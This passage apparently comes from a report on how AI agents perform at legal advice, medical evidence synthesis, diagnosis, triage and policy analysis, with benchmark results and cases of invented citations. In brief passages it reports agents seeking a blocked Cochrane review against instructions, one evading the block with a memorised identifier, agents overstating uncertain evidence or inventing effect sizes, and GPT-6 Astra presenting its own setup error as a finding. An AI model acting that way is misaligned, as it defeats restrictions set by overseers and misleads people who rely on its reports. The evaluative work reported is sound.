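Vals AI has also tested how well models advise people who have no lawyer, in a project with the investment group NextLadder Ventures. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models handled 252 situations involving the law of six states, with GPT-5 playing the person in need of help. The models could search the web and ask questions. They met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but 30% to 50% of those for naming a suitable local service, such as a legal-aid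 office.

The best model overall, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 76%, below the 80% that Vals AI set as the standard for a dependable first contact. That score gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the all-pass scores. On immigration, where a mistake can do serious harm, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 75% on the 262 questions in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026).

Many of these people can't get a good lawyer. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and that legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests, according to EconoTimes. An agent that explains eviction law correctly is useful to people in that position. But most of the models then referred people to a national directory, so a tenant with a court date would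 still have to work out which office covers her county.

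## Medical advice: what the studies show and whether it fits the patient

An agent that advises on treatment has to judge how reliable a study is, and then whether its findings apply to the person asking. Medicine has no equivalent of the ranking of courts, which largely settles how much a ruling counts in law. Even a trial from a famous hospital deserves little weight if half its patients dropped out.

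Suppose a woman of 55 asks an agent whether to take a daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. The agent needs to know from research how many heart attacks aspirin prevents and how many serious bleeds it causes. It also needs to know how likely this woman is to have a heart attack, whether she has ever had a stomach ulcer, and whether the burning in her chest that she mentions in passing is indigestion or heart disease.

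The two parts interact. Suppose the trials show that ten years of aspirin prevents a tenth of first heart attacks and causes 5 serious bleeds per 1,000 people. If $r$ is the ten-year risk of a heart attack without aspirin, the number prevented per 1,000 people is

$$1000 \times 0.1 \times r = 100\,r$$

Among people with a 20% risk of a heart attack, aspirin prevents 20 heart attacks and causes 5 bleeds. Among people with a 2% risk, it prevents 2 heart attacks and still causes 5 bleeds. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, aspirin is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 5%. An agent could give this woman bad advice by getting either the research or her risk wrong, even if it got the other right.

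### How reviewers grade evidence

The most trusted summaries of medical research are systematic reviews, which gather and grade all the research on one question by a fixed procedure. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, has published thousands of them. The reviewers first specify the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with and which outcomes matter. They then search for every study that qualifies, assess how each might be biased, and combine the results where the studies are similar enough.

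A common way to combine results is to weight each study by its precision. If study $i$ estimates an effect $\theta_i$ with standard error $\text{SE}_i$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}$$

Suppose a large trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and a small trial finds a drop of 10 points, with a standard error of 3. The large trial gets nine times the weight, so the combined estimate is 4.6 points. A simple average would be 7 points.

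This arithmetic assumes that the studies are sound, so reviewers also grade how certain they are of each result. Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe what patients chose usually starts at low, because of confounders like stone size in the kidney-stone figures. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons: the studies were poorly run, their results conflict, they measured something other than what the reader wants to know, they were too small, or researchers probably left unwelcome results unpublished. A very large effect can raise the grade.

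How certain a finding is and how large the effect is are separate questions. A review may find that a treatment halves deaths but grade the evidence as very low certainty, which means the true effect could easily be quite different. An agent that tells a patient the effect without the certainty has misled her, even if every number in its answer is correct.

### Writing the conclusion without seeing the review

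In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do what Cochrane's reviewers do. For their test, SciConBench, they turn each Cochrane review's stated objectives into a question and use the review's conclusions as the reference answer. SciConBench had 9,214 questions by October 2026, and the researchers add more every month. They test agents on questions from recent reviews, which older models cannot have seen in training.

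An agent with a search engine could look up the review, so Jung and colleagues filter out Cochrane's own pages, anything with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review. Agents often looked for the review even though they had been told not to use it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got one review by entering the article's identifier, which it had memorised, into a public database, and the researchers had to block that method.

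To mark an answer, software splits it into single facts and a language model compares each one with the review. The review may support the fact, contradict it or not mention it. Factual precision measures how correct the answer is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts supported}}{\text{all facts}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{facts contradicted}}{\text{all facts}}\right)$$

Factual recall measures how complete it is, as the share of facts in the review's conclusions that also appear in the answer. F1 combines the two so that a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on the other:

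$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An answer about aspirin might state 20 facts, of which the review supports 10, contradicts 2 and doesn't mention 8. Its precision would be $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If it included 4 of the 8 facts in the review's conclusions, its recall would be 0.5 and its F1 would be 0.47.

That imaginary answer would beat the average of every agent tested with the reviews blocked. When the benchmark came out, the best score under that condition was 0.337, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested newer models on 185 reviews:

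| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.295 | 0.430 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

The questions were not the same as before, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

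The precision figures understate accuracy. In the earlier round, the review supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts and contradicted 6%. It didn't mention the other 49%, some of which could still be true. The marking model also reads only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it would mark down a correct statement that appears only in the full text. Even doctors found the marking difficult. Two who could read the full reviews gave the same label to 69% of the facts they checked for precision. The marking model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

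With the reviews blocked, even the model with the highest recall left out, on average, more than half of what the reviewers put in their conclusions. Low recall is harder to excuse because those conclusions contain what reviewers think a reader most needs to know.

Jung and colleagues haven't tested how well a person would do. They submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers and got an F1 of 0.95, which shows that the marking works but isn't a human score. A Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce, and a family doctor with an afternoon and a search engine might score well below GPT-6.1 Sol.

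Their comparison of different levels of access is more useful to a buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory, 0.382 when it could search freely, and 0.297 when it could search but the researchers blocked the reviews. Four open-weight models showed the same pattern. For these models, nearly all the benefit of searching came from finding a summary that experts had already written. That works for the woman asking about aspirin, because reviewers have covered aspirin thoroughly. Anyone whose question has no review has reason to be wary, because the agent will answer just as confidently.

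### Half the answers contradict the review

In another test, Jung and colleagues blocked nothing and put 268 questions to three tools that people already use. The tools were OpenEvidence, which is made for clinicians; Google's AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results; and Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat.

| Tool | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one contradiction | Review's facts that the answers covered |
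|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 3.0% | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| Google AI Overview | 5.5% | 56.3% | 33.6% |
| Google AI Mode | 6.2% | 59.0% | 35.2% |

The first two columns describe the same errors. OpenEvidence's answers contain at least 28 facts on average. If each fact independently had a 3% chance of contradicting the review, the share of answers with at least one contradiction would be

$$1 - 0.97^{28} \approx 57\%$$

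The actual figure is slightly lower. So it is fair to say both that half of OpenEvidence's answers contradict the evidence and that 97% of its facts don't. A long answer will nearly always look worse on the first measure, which also magnifies marking errors, as the all-pass score does in law.

How much an error matters to a patient depends on which fact is wrong. In a manual check of 30 conclusions from the main test, Jung and colleagues found some that reversed the effect of a treatment and others that misstated how certain the evidence was. In their example of the second kind, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows the DASH diet reduces both the risk factors for heart disease and the disease itself. The review graded the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths as low or very low. The diet is well known for lowering blood pressure, and high blood pressure is a risk factor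 for heart attacks. But a treatment can improve a risk factor without preventing the disease, which is why reviewers lower the grade.

Their example of a reversed effect is less convincing. The question was about surgery for bleeding in the brain. The review concluded that removing the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The agent wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no significant improvement from early open surgery. That is a fair account of those two trials, but it covers only one kind of operation, while the review covered surgery to remove the clot in general. A surgeon would want to know both findings, so the agent's real mistake was to answer a broad question with a narrow finding.

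An answer can also differ from a Cochrane review because the review is out of date or because experts disagree about how to grade the same trials. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that reviews depend on human judgment and may lean towards Western clinical research. These explanations probably account for few of the contradictions because the test used recent reviews, so they are better reasons to doubt any single contradiction than to dismiss the overall rate.

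In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung infers that the tools probably failed when combining the evidence, since the right answer was often available online. The agents' logs support this. In 18 of the 20 logs the team read closely, the agent made a mistake combining the evidence, while it chose or found sources badly in only 6. Some agents retrieved the Cochrane review, which called the evidence very uncertain, but still reported that the treatment worked. Others gave exact effect sizes that were not in any document they had retrieved.

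### Diagnosis from a few sentences

Agents look much better when the task is to find out what is wrong with a patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences. In one, a man of 52 in Argentina has a fever and dangerously low oxygen, and scans show shadows on his lungs. The doctor or agent can then do three things:

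1. It can ask about the patient's history or examination.
2. It can order a specific test, at a price taken from a US hospital system's list.
3. It can commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model with the full case file answers questions and gives out test results only when asked. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A diagnosis that scores 4 may be missing a detail, but the patient's care would hardly change.

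Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that would best tell those diseases apart. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. This design addresses a problem with the scientific agents described earlier, which often proposed a hypothesis and never tested it.

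The journal *Science* published the latest results in October 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main figures:

| Who made the diagnosis | Very hard published cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and the internet | 36% | 47% |
| Physicians without references | 22% | not given |

The physicians were generalists working alone. The study didn't test specialists or whole teams, who would handle the very hard cases in practice. References alone raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, which suggests that part of their difficulty was recalling rare diseases, where a language model has an obvious advantage. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because they are closer to what a generalist sees, and the gap in those cases is still 33 points.

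The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that stronger models account for a large part of the improvement and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850 each. At one setting, adding the five-doctor arrangement raised accuracy only to 79.9% but cut the average cost by more than two thirds, to $2,397, which is less than the physicians spent.

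These results are strong evidence against the claim that an agent can only match a question to a familiar answer. The agent started with so little information that it had to work out which facts would distinguish the remaining possibilities.

### What a simulated patient leaves out

When a doctor or agent orders a test that the real patient never had, the model holding the case file makes up a plausible result. Nori and colleagues chose this approach because their first version replied "Not Available", which revealed that the test was irrelevant. But the model has access to the diagnosis, so the results it makes up could hint at the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave the diagnosis away. A subtler bias would be harder for them to see. In the 2025 version, an OpenAI model made up the results, and MAI-DxO does best with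 OpenAI models, which may associate the same results with the same diseases.

The agent's scores could also be higher because its models saw some of the cases in training. In 2025, the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases as a check, because many of them were published after the models' training data ended. That check is weaker for the latest results, because GPT-5.5 is newer and may have been trained on those cases. MAI-DxO scored nearly as well on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records and are less likely than famous published puzzles to be in the training data.

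The selection of cases matters more. A medical journal publishes a case because it is unusual and because somebody eventually solved it. Nobody in such a set has a cough that will clear up by Thursday. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and that an agent suspects it in 90% of those who have it and 2% of those who don't. Of the patients it alarms, the share who are actually ill is

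$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4\%$$

The other 96% would face unnecessary worry and further tests. An agent's score on patients who all have a condition to find can't measure how often it would raise such false alarms. Even the emergency cases came from admitted patients, so they leave out the people a doctor would have sent home.

A simulated patient also answers in clear medical language, never forgets a drug and never plays down how much she drinks. The agent doesn't have to notice that she winces when she sits. The test ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't cover the choice of treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes, a limitation to keep in mind when reading the announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to KSL's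 *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the researchers will next test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Trials in working clinics

Studies with real patients are fewer, and their results are more modest. The largest comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others didn't. The tool ran on GPT-4o and read the clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician still made every decision. AI Consult showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the clinician had to look at before going on.

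Independent doctors then read a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. They saw only the notes, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write fuller notes could have made the care look better than it was. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool could do little to change that figure.

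In a study posted in 2026, Google tried its diagnostic agent, AMIE, on 100 patients at a US academic medical centre. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent-care appointment. A human supervisor watched each chat and could stop it, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group of patients, so it can't show that anyone got better care.

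In both trials, the agent's advice went through a clinician before reaching the patient. The trials are good evidence for using an agent as a second check, but they provide little evidence about an agent that advises alone. Patients who consult a chatbot on their own may also leave out information needed for good advice.

### How soon to see a doctor

Before a diagnosis, a patient has to decide whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or wait. Doctors use the word "triage" for sorting cases by urgency. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each, and asked the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency for each one.

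It chose too low a level in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, which are textbook emergencies. But it told some patients to see a doctor within a day or two when they had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or when their breathing was about to fail.

The 52% is probably higher than the failure rate in normal use. Researchers who repeated part of the test on five other models found that the format caused many of the errors. When a model had to answer with one of four letters, it sometimes chose less urgent care for a patient it told to go to hospital when answering in its own words. For an asthma attack, the share of correct advice rose from 48% to 80% when the patient wrote naturally and the model replied freely. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health, so its failure rate in normal use remains unknown.

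Another Mount Sinai result is harder to attribute to the format. In some versions of a case, a friend or relative said that the symptoms were nothing serious. In borderline cases, this remark made the chatbot much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, even though the format stayed the same. A relative's opinion is weak evidence about whether a patient's airway is blocked, so an adviser who recommends less urgent care because of it is relying on the wrong cue.

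### False advice in a hospital note

A different Mount Sinai team tested whether 20 language models would accept medical falsehoods, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* the same month. Some of the test texts were real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The others were health myths from Reddit and short cases written by doctors. The models accepted the false statement about 32% of the time overall, but nearly half the time in the hospital notes and about 9% of the time in the Reddit posts.

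The discharge notes and Reddit posts contained different falsehoods, so the difference in acceptance doesn't show that the models trusted the official format. Many people have debunked the popular myths on Reddit, and the models' training text probably includes some of that debunking, whereas nobody had needed to refute an invented line in a discharge note. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the false statement and added that a senior clinician endorsed it, which raised acceptance only from about 32% to 35%. Saying instead that everybody believed the claim lowered acceptance to about 12%.

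So a respectable source does make these models more likely to accept false claims, but by less than the gap in results between hospital notes and Reddit implies. The models varied widely, with OpenAI's the least susceptible and the worst accepting more than 60% of the falsehoods. The finding about notes matters to hospitals whatever its cause, because an agent that summarises records will sometimes encounter a mistake, such as a dose with an extra zero. It may copy the mistake into a summary that the next doctor trusts.

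### Why an agent can diagnose well and summarise badly

An agent can outperform doctors at diagnosing baffling illnesses yet struggle to summarise trials, partly because the two tests use different human comparisons. MAI-DxO was compared with generalists working alone, most of whom failed. SciConBench compares an answer written in minutes with the work of a team that may have spent two years on it. If a panel of specialists had diagnosed the hard cases, and a lone doctor had answered SciConBench's questions using a search engine, the agents might look weaker at diagnosis and stronger at summarising trials.

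Diagnoses and conclusions about treatments are also marked differently. A diagnosis is one statement, and MAI-DxO gets full credit even if a detail is missing. A conclusion about a treatment contains dozens of statements, and each has to be right about the outcome, the comparison and the certainty. The lawyers' tests showed a similar effect, where answers earned 91% of the points but only 55% passed.

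These differences probably don't explain everything, because the two tasks also reward different habits. In diagnosis, the clues overlap, so an agent that misreads one can recover by ordering another test. Every case in the set also has an answer, so an agent does better by committing to one. When reviewers weigh research, the right conclusion is often that nobody knows yet. Researchers tend to describe their own results hopefully, and an agent that follows their wording will overstate the findings. The logs in which agents turned "very uncertain" into "effective" fit this explanation, and they are some of the better evidence for premise 3.

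MAI-DxO's test ends with the diagnosis, and SciConBench's questions don't involve a particular patient. An agent could do well on both and still give bad advice to the woman who asked about aspirin, because neither tests whether it would connect her old ulcer with the number of bleeds in the trials.

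## Policy analysis: what a measure would cause

Doctors can learn from trials roughly how many heart attacks aspirin prevents. Someone who advises a government usually has less evidence, because governments rarely try a measure in randomly chosen places before they impose it everywhere. Suppose an aide to an Ohio legislator asks an agent whether the state should raise its minimum wage from about $11 an hour to $15. A café owner might respond by raising her prices, cutting shifts or accepting a smaller profit, and the aide needs to know what thousands of employers like her would do.

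### Five steps, few of them checkable

Textbooks divide policy analysis in slightly different ways, but most versions include these steps:

| Step | The minimum-wage question | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Is the aim to reduce poverty, raise low pay or cut spending on benefits? | Whether the analyst asked |
| Find evidence | What happened after earlier rises? | Whether the studies exist and support the claims, but not easily whether the analyst missed any |
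| Estimate what each option would cause | How would $13, $15 or no change affect jobs, hours and prices? | The arithmetic now, and the forecast years later if at all |
| Weigh costs and values | Are higher wages for many worth lost jobs for some? | The sums, but not how much each outcome should count |
| Recommend | $15, a smaller rise, or something else, such as a tax credit | Whether the advice follows from the earlier steps |

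In 2019, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would increase the pay of 17 million workers, lift 1.3 million people out of poverty and put 1.3 million out of work. It gave a two-thirds chance that the job losses would be between about zero and 3.7 million. Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about the measure, so if an aide asks whether to support it, an agent that answers "yes" has made a value judgment on the aide's behalf.

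Congress never passed the measure, so nobody will learn how good the forecast was. When a government does act, it often phases the change in over years, and a recession or a new factory may also change employment in that time. Unlike a lawyer, who usually finds out who won the case, a policy analyst may never learn that a forecast was badly wrong, and neither may a company training an agent to do this work.

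### One wage rise, three answers

States with high minimum wages tend to be rich, and rich states differ from poor ones in many ways that affect employment. Comparing states therefore shows how employment varies with the minimum wage, but doesn't by itself show what raising the minimum wage would do to employment.

The economists David Card and Alan Krueger found a better comparison. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, while neighbouring Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise, and counted staff in full-time equivalents.

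| Average staff per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

An analyst who compared the states only after the rise would see almost no difference, and would miss that New Jersey's restaurants had started with about three fewer staff. Following New Jersey alone would suggest a small gain, but that ignores the weak economy at the time, which affected both states. Card and Krueger subtracted Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, a method that economists call difference in differences:

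$$0.59 - (-2.16) = 2.75$$

By this estimate, the rise added almost three jobs per restaurant. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true effect could easily have been close to zero. The estimate also depends on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would have lost as many staff as Pennsylvania's if the wage had stayed the same. This matters a great deal because most of the estimated effect comes from the fall in staff in Pennsylvania.

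Two other economists, David Neumark and William Wascher, later collected payroll records from restaurants in the same states and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with government payroll data that showed little effect either way. On the Maryland scale, a common five-point scale for grading policy studies, a bare correlation scores 1 and a randomised trial scores 5. Both teams' studies would score 3, so an agent that graded them correctly couldn't tell from the grades which to believe. It would have to check how each team chose its restaurants and measured employment.

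An agent could mislead the aide even if it cited only real studies. It might find Card and Krueger's study first, because it is famous, and tell the aide that minimum wages don't reduce employment. But New Jersey raised its minimum wage by 19%, and going from $11 to $15 would be a 36% increase. An employer who can absorb a 19% increase may not be able to absorb one of 36%. The agent might also count ten articles about the New Jersey study as ten separate findings, as some models did with reprinted news stories.

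### Predicting the results of trials

Where governments have run randomised trials, researchers can test a model by asking it to predict the results. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 US survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was just as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained. This is a good result, but those experiments mostly measured what people said after reading a text, while governments usually want to change what people do.

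*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on that harder task. It used two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, with official records of who got vaccinated. For each participant, the model read a description of the trial, the person and the treatment they received, and gave a probability that they would get vaccinated. The predicted effect of a treatment was the difference in predicted vaccination between the group that received it and the group that got nothing.

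In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points among the participants used to score the models' predictions. Four open-weight models with extra training on related experiments and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, came close at 4.2 points, but the published result may have been in its training data. Without extra training, three of the four open-weight models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, but it barely rose with either. That error looks like a stereotype learned from text, which supports the critics.

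Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open-weight models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial. This made the errors much smaller, but a model is less useful if it needs data from the trial it is meant to predict. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points across all the treatments in each trial.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
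| The pilot's own results, with no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No effect" for every treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

Someone who always answered "no effect" would have done about as well as the models. In Ghana, the models had largely learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, and this was of little use for other villages.

The Swedish models did learn something about individuals. They reduced the squared error of individual predictions by 15% to 17%, although a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. A model can score well on individuals and still miss the effect of a policy. If an accurate forecast is shifted by 5 points for everyone, its Brier score gets worse by only

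$$0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

but 5 points is more than the whole effect of the payment.

Batistoni and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce what people did without learning how an intervention changes it. The errors in the last row of the table limit what we can infer about the models trained on the pilot, because they are consistent with those models having learned the effects or having learned nothing. Future tests may have the same problem, since even a trial with nearly 5,000 Swedes was too small to distinguish a model that predicts the effects well from one that has learned nothing about them. The experiment also used older or smaller models and had them simulate people one at a time. A policy agent would more likely reason from earlier research on cash incentives, which this experiment didn't test.

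Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got better results on direction in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Their simulated participants responded in the same direction as people in three foreign-policy experiments, though simulations of this kind can get the size of an effect wrong. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. That is sensible, but it would help the aide very little, because the argument about a $15 minimum wage is mostly about the size of its effects.

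It is safer to keep the trial and use the model's predictions to make the trial's estimate more precise, as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) proposes. Batistoni and colleagues tried a version of this in which bad predictions can't bias the result. In Sweden, the gain in precision was equivalent to adding as many as 250 participants to the existing 1,657.

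### Checking and summarising other people's research

An analyst also has to find mistakes in published studies. In an experiment reported in 2025, Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce results from social-science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some had its help, and some had to let the AI lead with minimal guidance. Teams without AI reproduced results 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. Teams with AI help reproduced results as often as those without it but found fewer major errors. The models used are now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The finding that AI help may have made people less alert to errors is more likely to still apply.

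Language models can also overgeneralise when they summarise research. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". The odds of such a conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same research. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. In a summary of the New Jersey study with this fault, the aide would read that minimum wages don't reduce employment, but not that the study covered only a single rise in 1992 and only fast-food restaurants in two neighbouring states.

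The evidence on policy work is more limited than the evidence on law or medicine. Vals AI's legal questions and the Cochrane questions test whole answers against what experts thought an answer needed. The policy experiments test single steps, mostly with old models, and none tests an agent on the whole process from a vague request to a recommendation.

### Research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on something closer to a whole job, though not on public policy. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work in October, including short research reports and plans for research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt, with no human help.

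In November, Hong (2026) reported Epoch's results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. When people graded the models' work against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed this difference. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to have a model review its own policy memo.

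*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A policy agent could make the same mistake by reporting a fall in employment that came from a change in how a statistics office counts part-time staff.

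The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also averaged 65%. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's newer model closed about half the remaining gap within weeks. But Hong and colleagues point out that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

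### References to studies that don't exist

Governments have published policy reports with invented references, even though checking that a cited study exists is one of the easiest checks to make. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that some of the sources in the published report did not exist.

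According to letters and e-mails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by another scholar under a false title. In another e-mail, the department noted that Deloitte had three times cited a court case about welfare debts under the number of an unrelated migration case. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a judgment.

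The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and admitted that this probably contributed to the errors. The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. Rudge replied, in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, that nobody could trust the recommendations when their foundation was flawed. The letters don't establish that AI produced the recommendations. But if Deloitte could replace the references without changing any findings, the findings didn't depend on them, and readers who took the references as support were misled.

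In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described another case, in which a plan for a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors cited fake studies under real researchers' names. By June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had collected five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or semi-official documents. These cases don't show how often agents invent references in policy work, because nobody reports on the documents whose references were sound.

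The most serious case reached a US court. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told organisations applying for teenage-pregnancy grants that they had to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. The law reserves three quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the department cited seven sources for body literacy. A lawyer for the grant recipients who sued found that two didn't exist. Three more named real authors but the wrong journals, and the articles she thought the department might have meant didn't support its claims.

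Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in August that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He said only that studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, which is more cautious than Crosscheck's headline summary. Langreo (2026) reports in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* that the court blocked the new emphasis on abstinence.

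Accounts differ on what the ruling meant for existing grants. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) presents it as protecting local programmes. *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood's Sex Ed Programs for Now* (Ertelt, 2026), published by an anti-abortion outlet, reports that the order covers future grants and that Planned Parenthood's programmes remain unfunded.

### The duty to give reasons

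Cooper accepted that HHS may form its own view of how to reduce teenage pregnancy. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law on how agencies make decisions, bars it from imposing unreasonable or unexplained conditions. Courts set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. European Union law also requires institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts.

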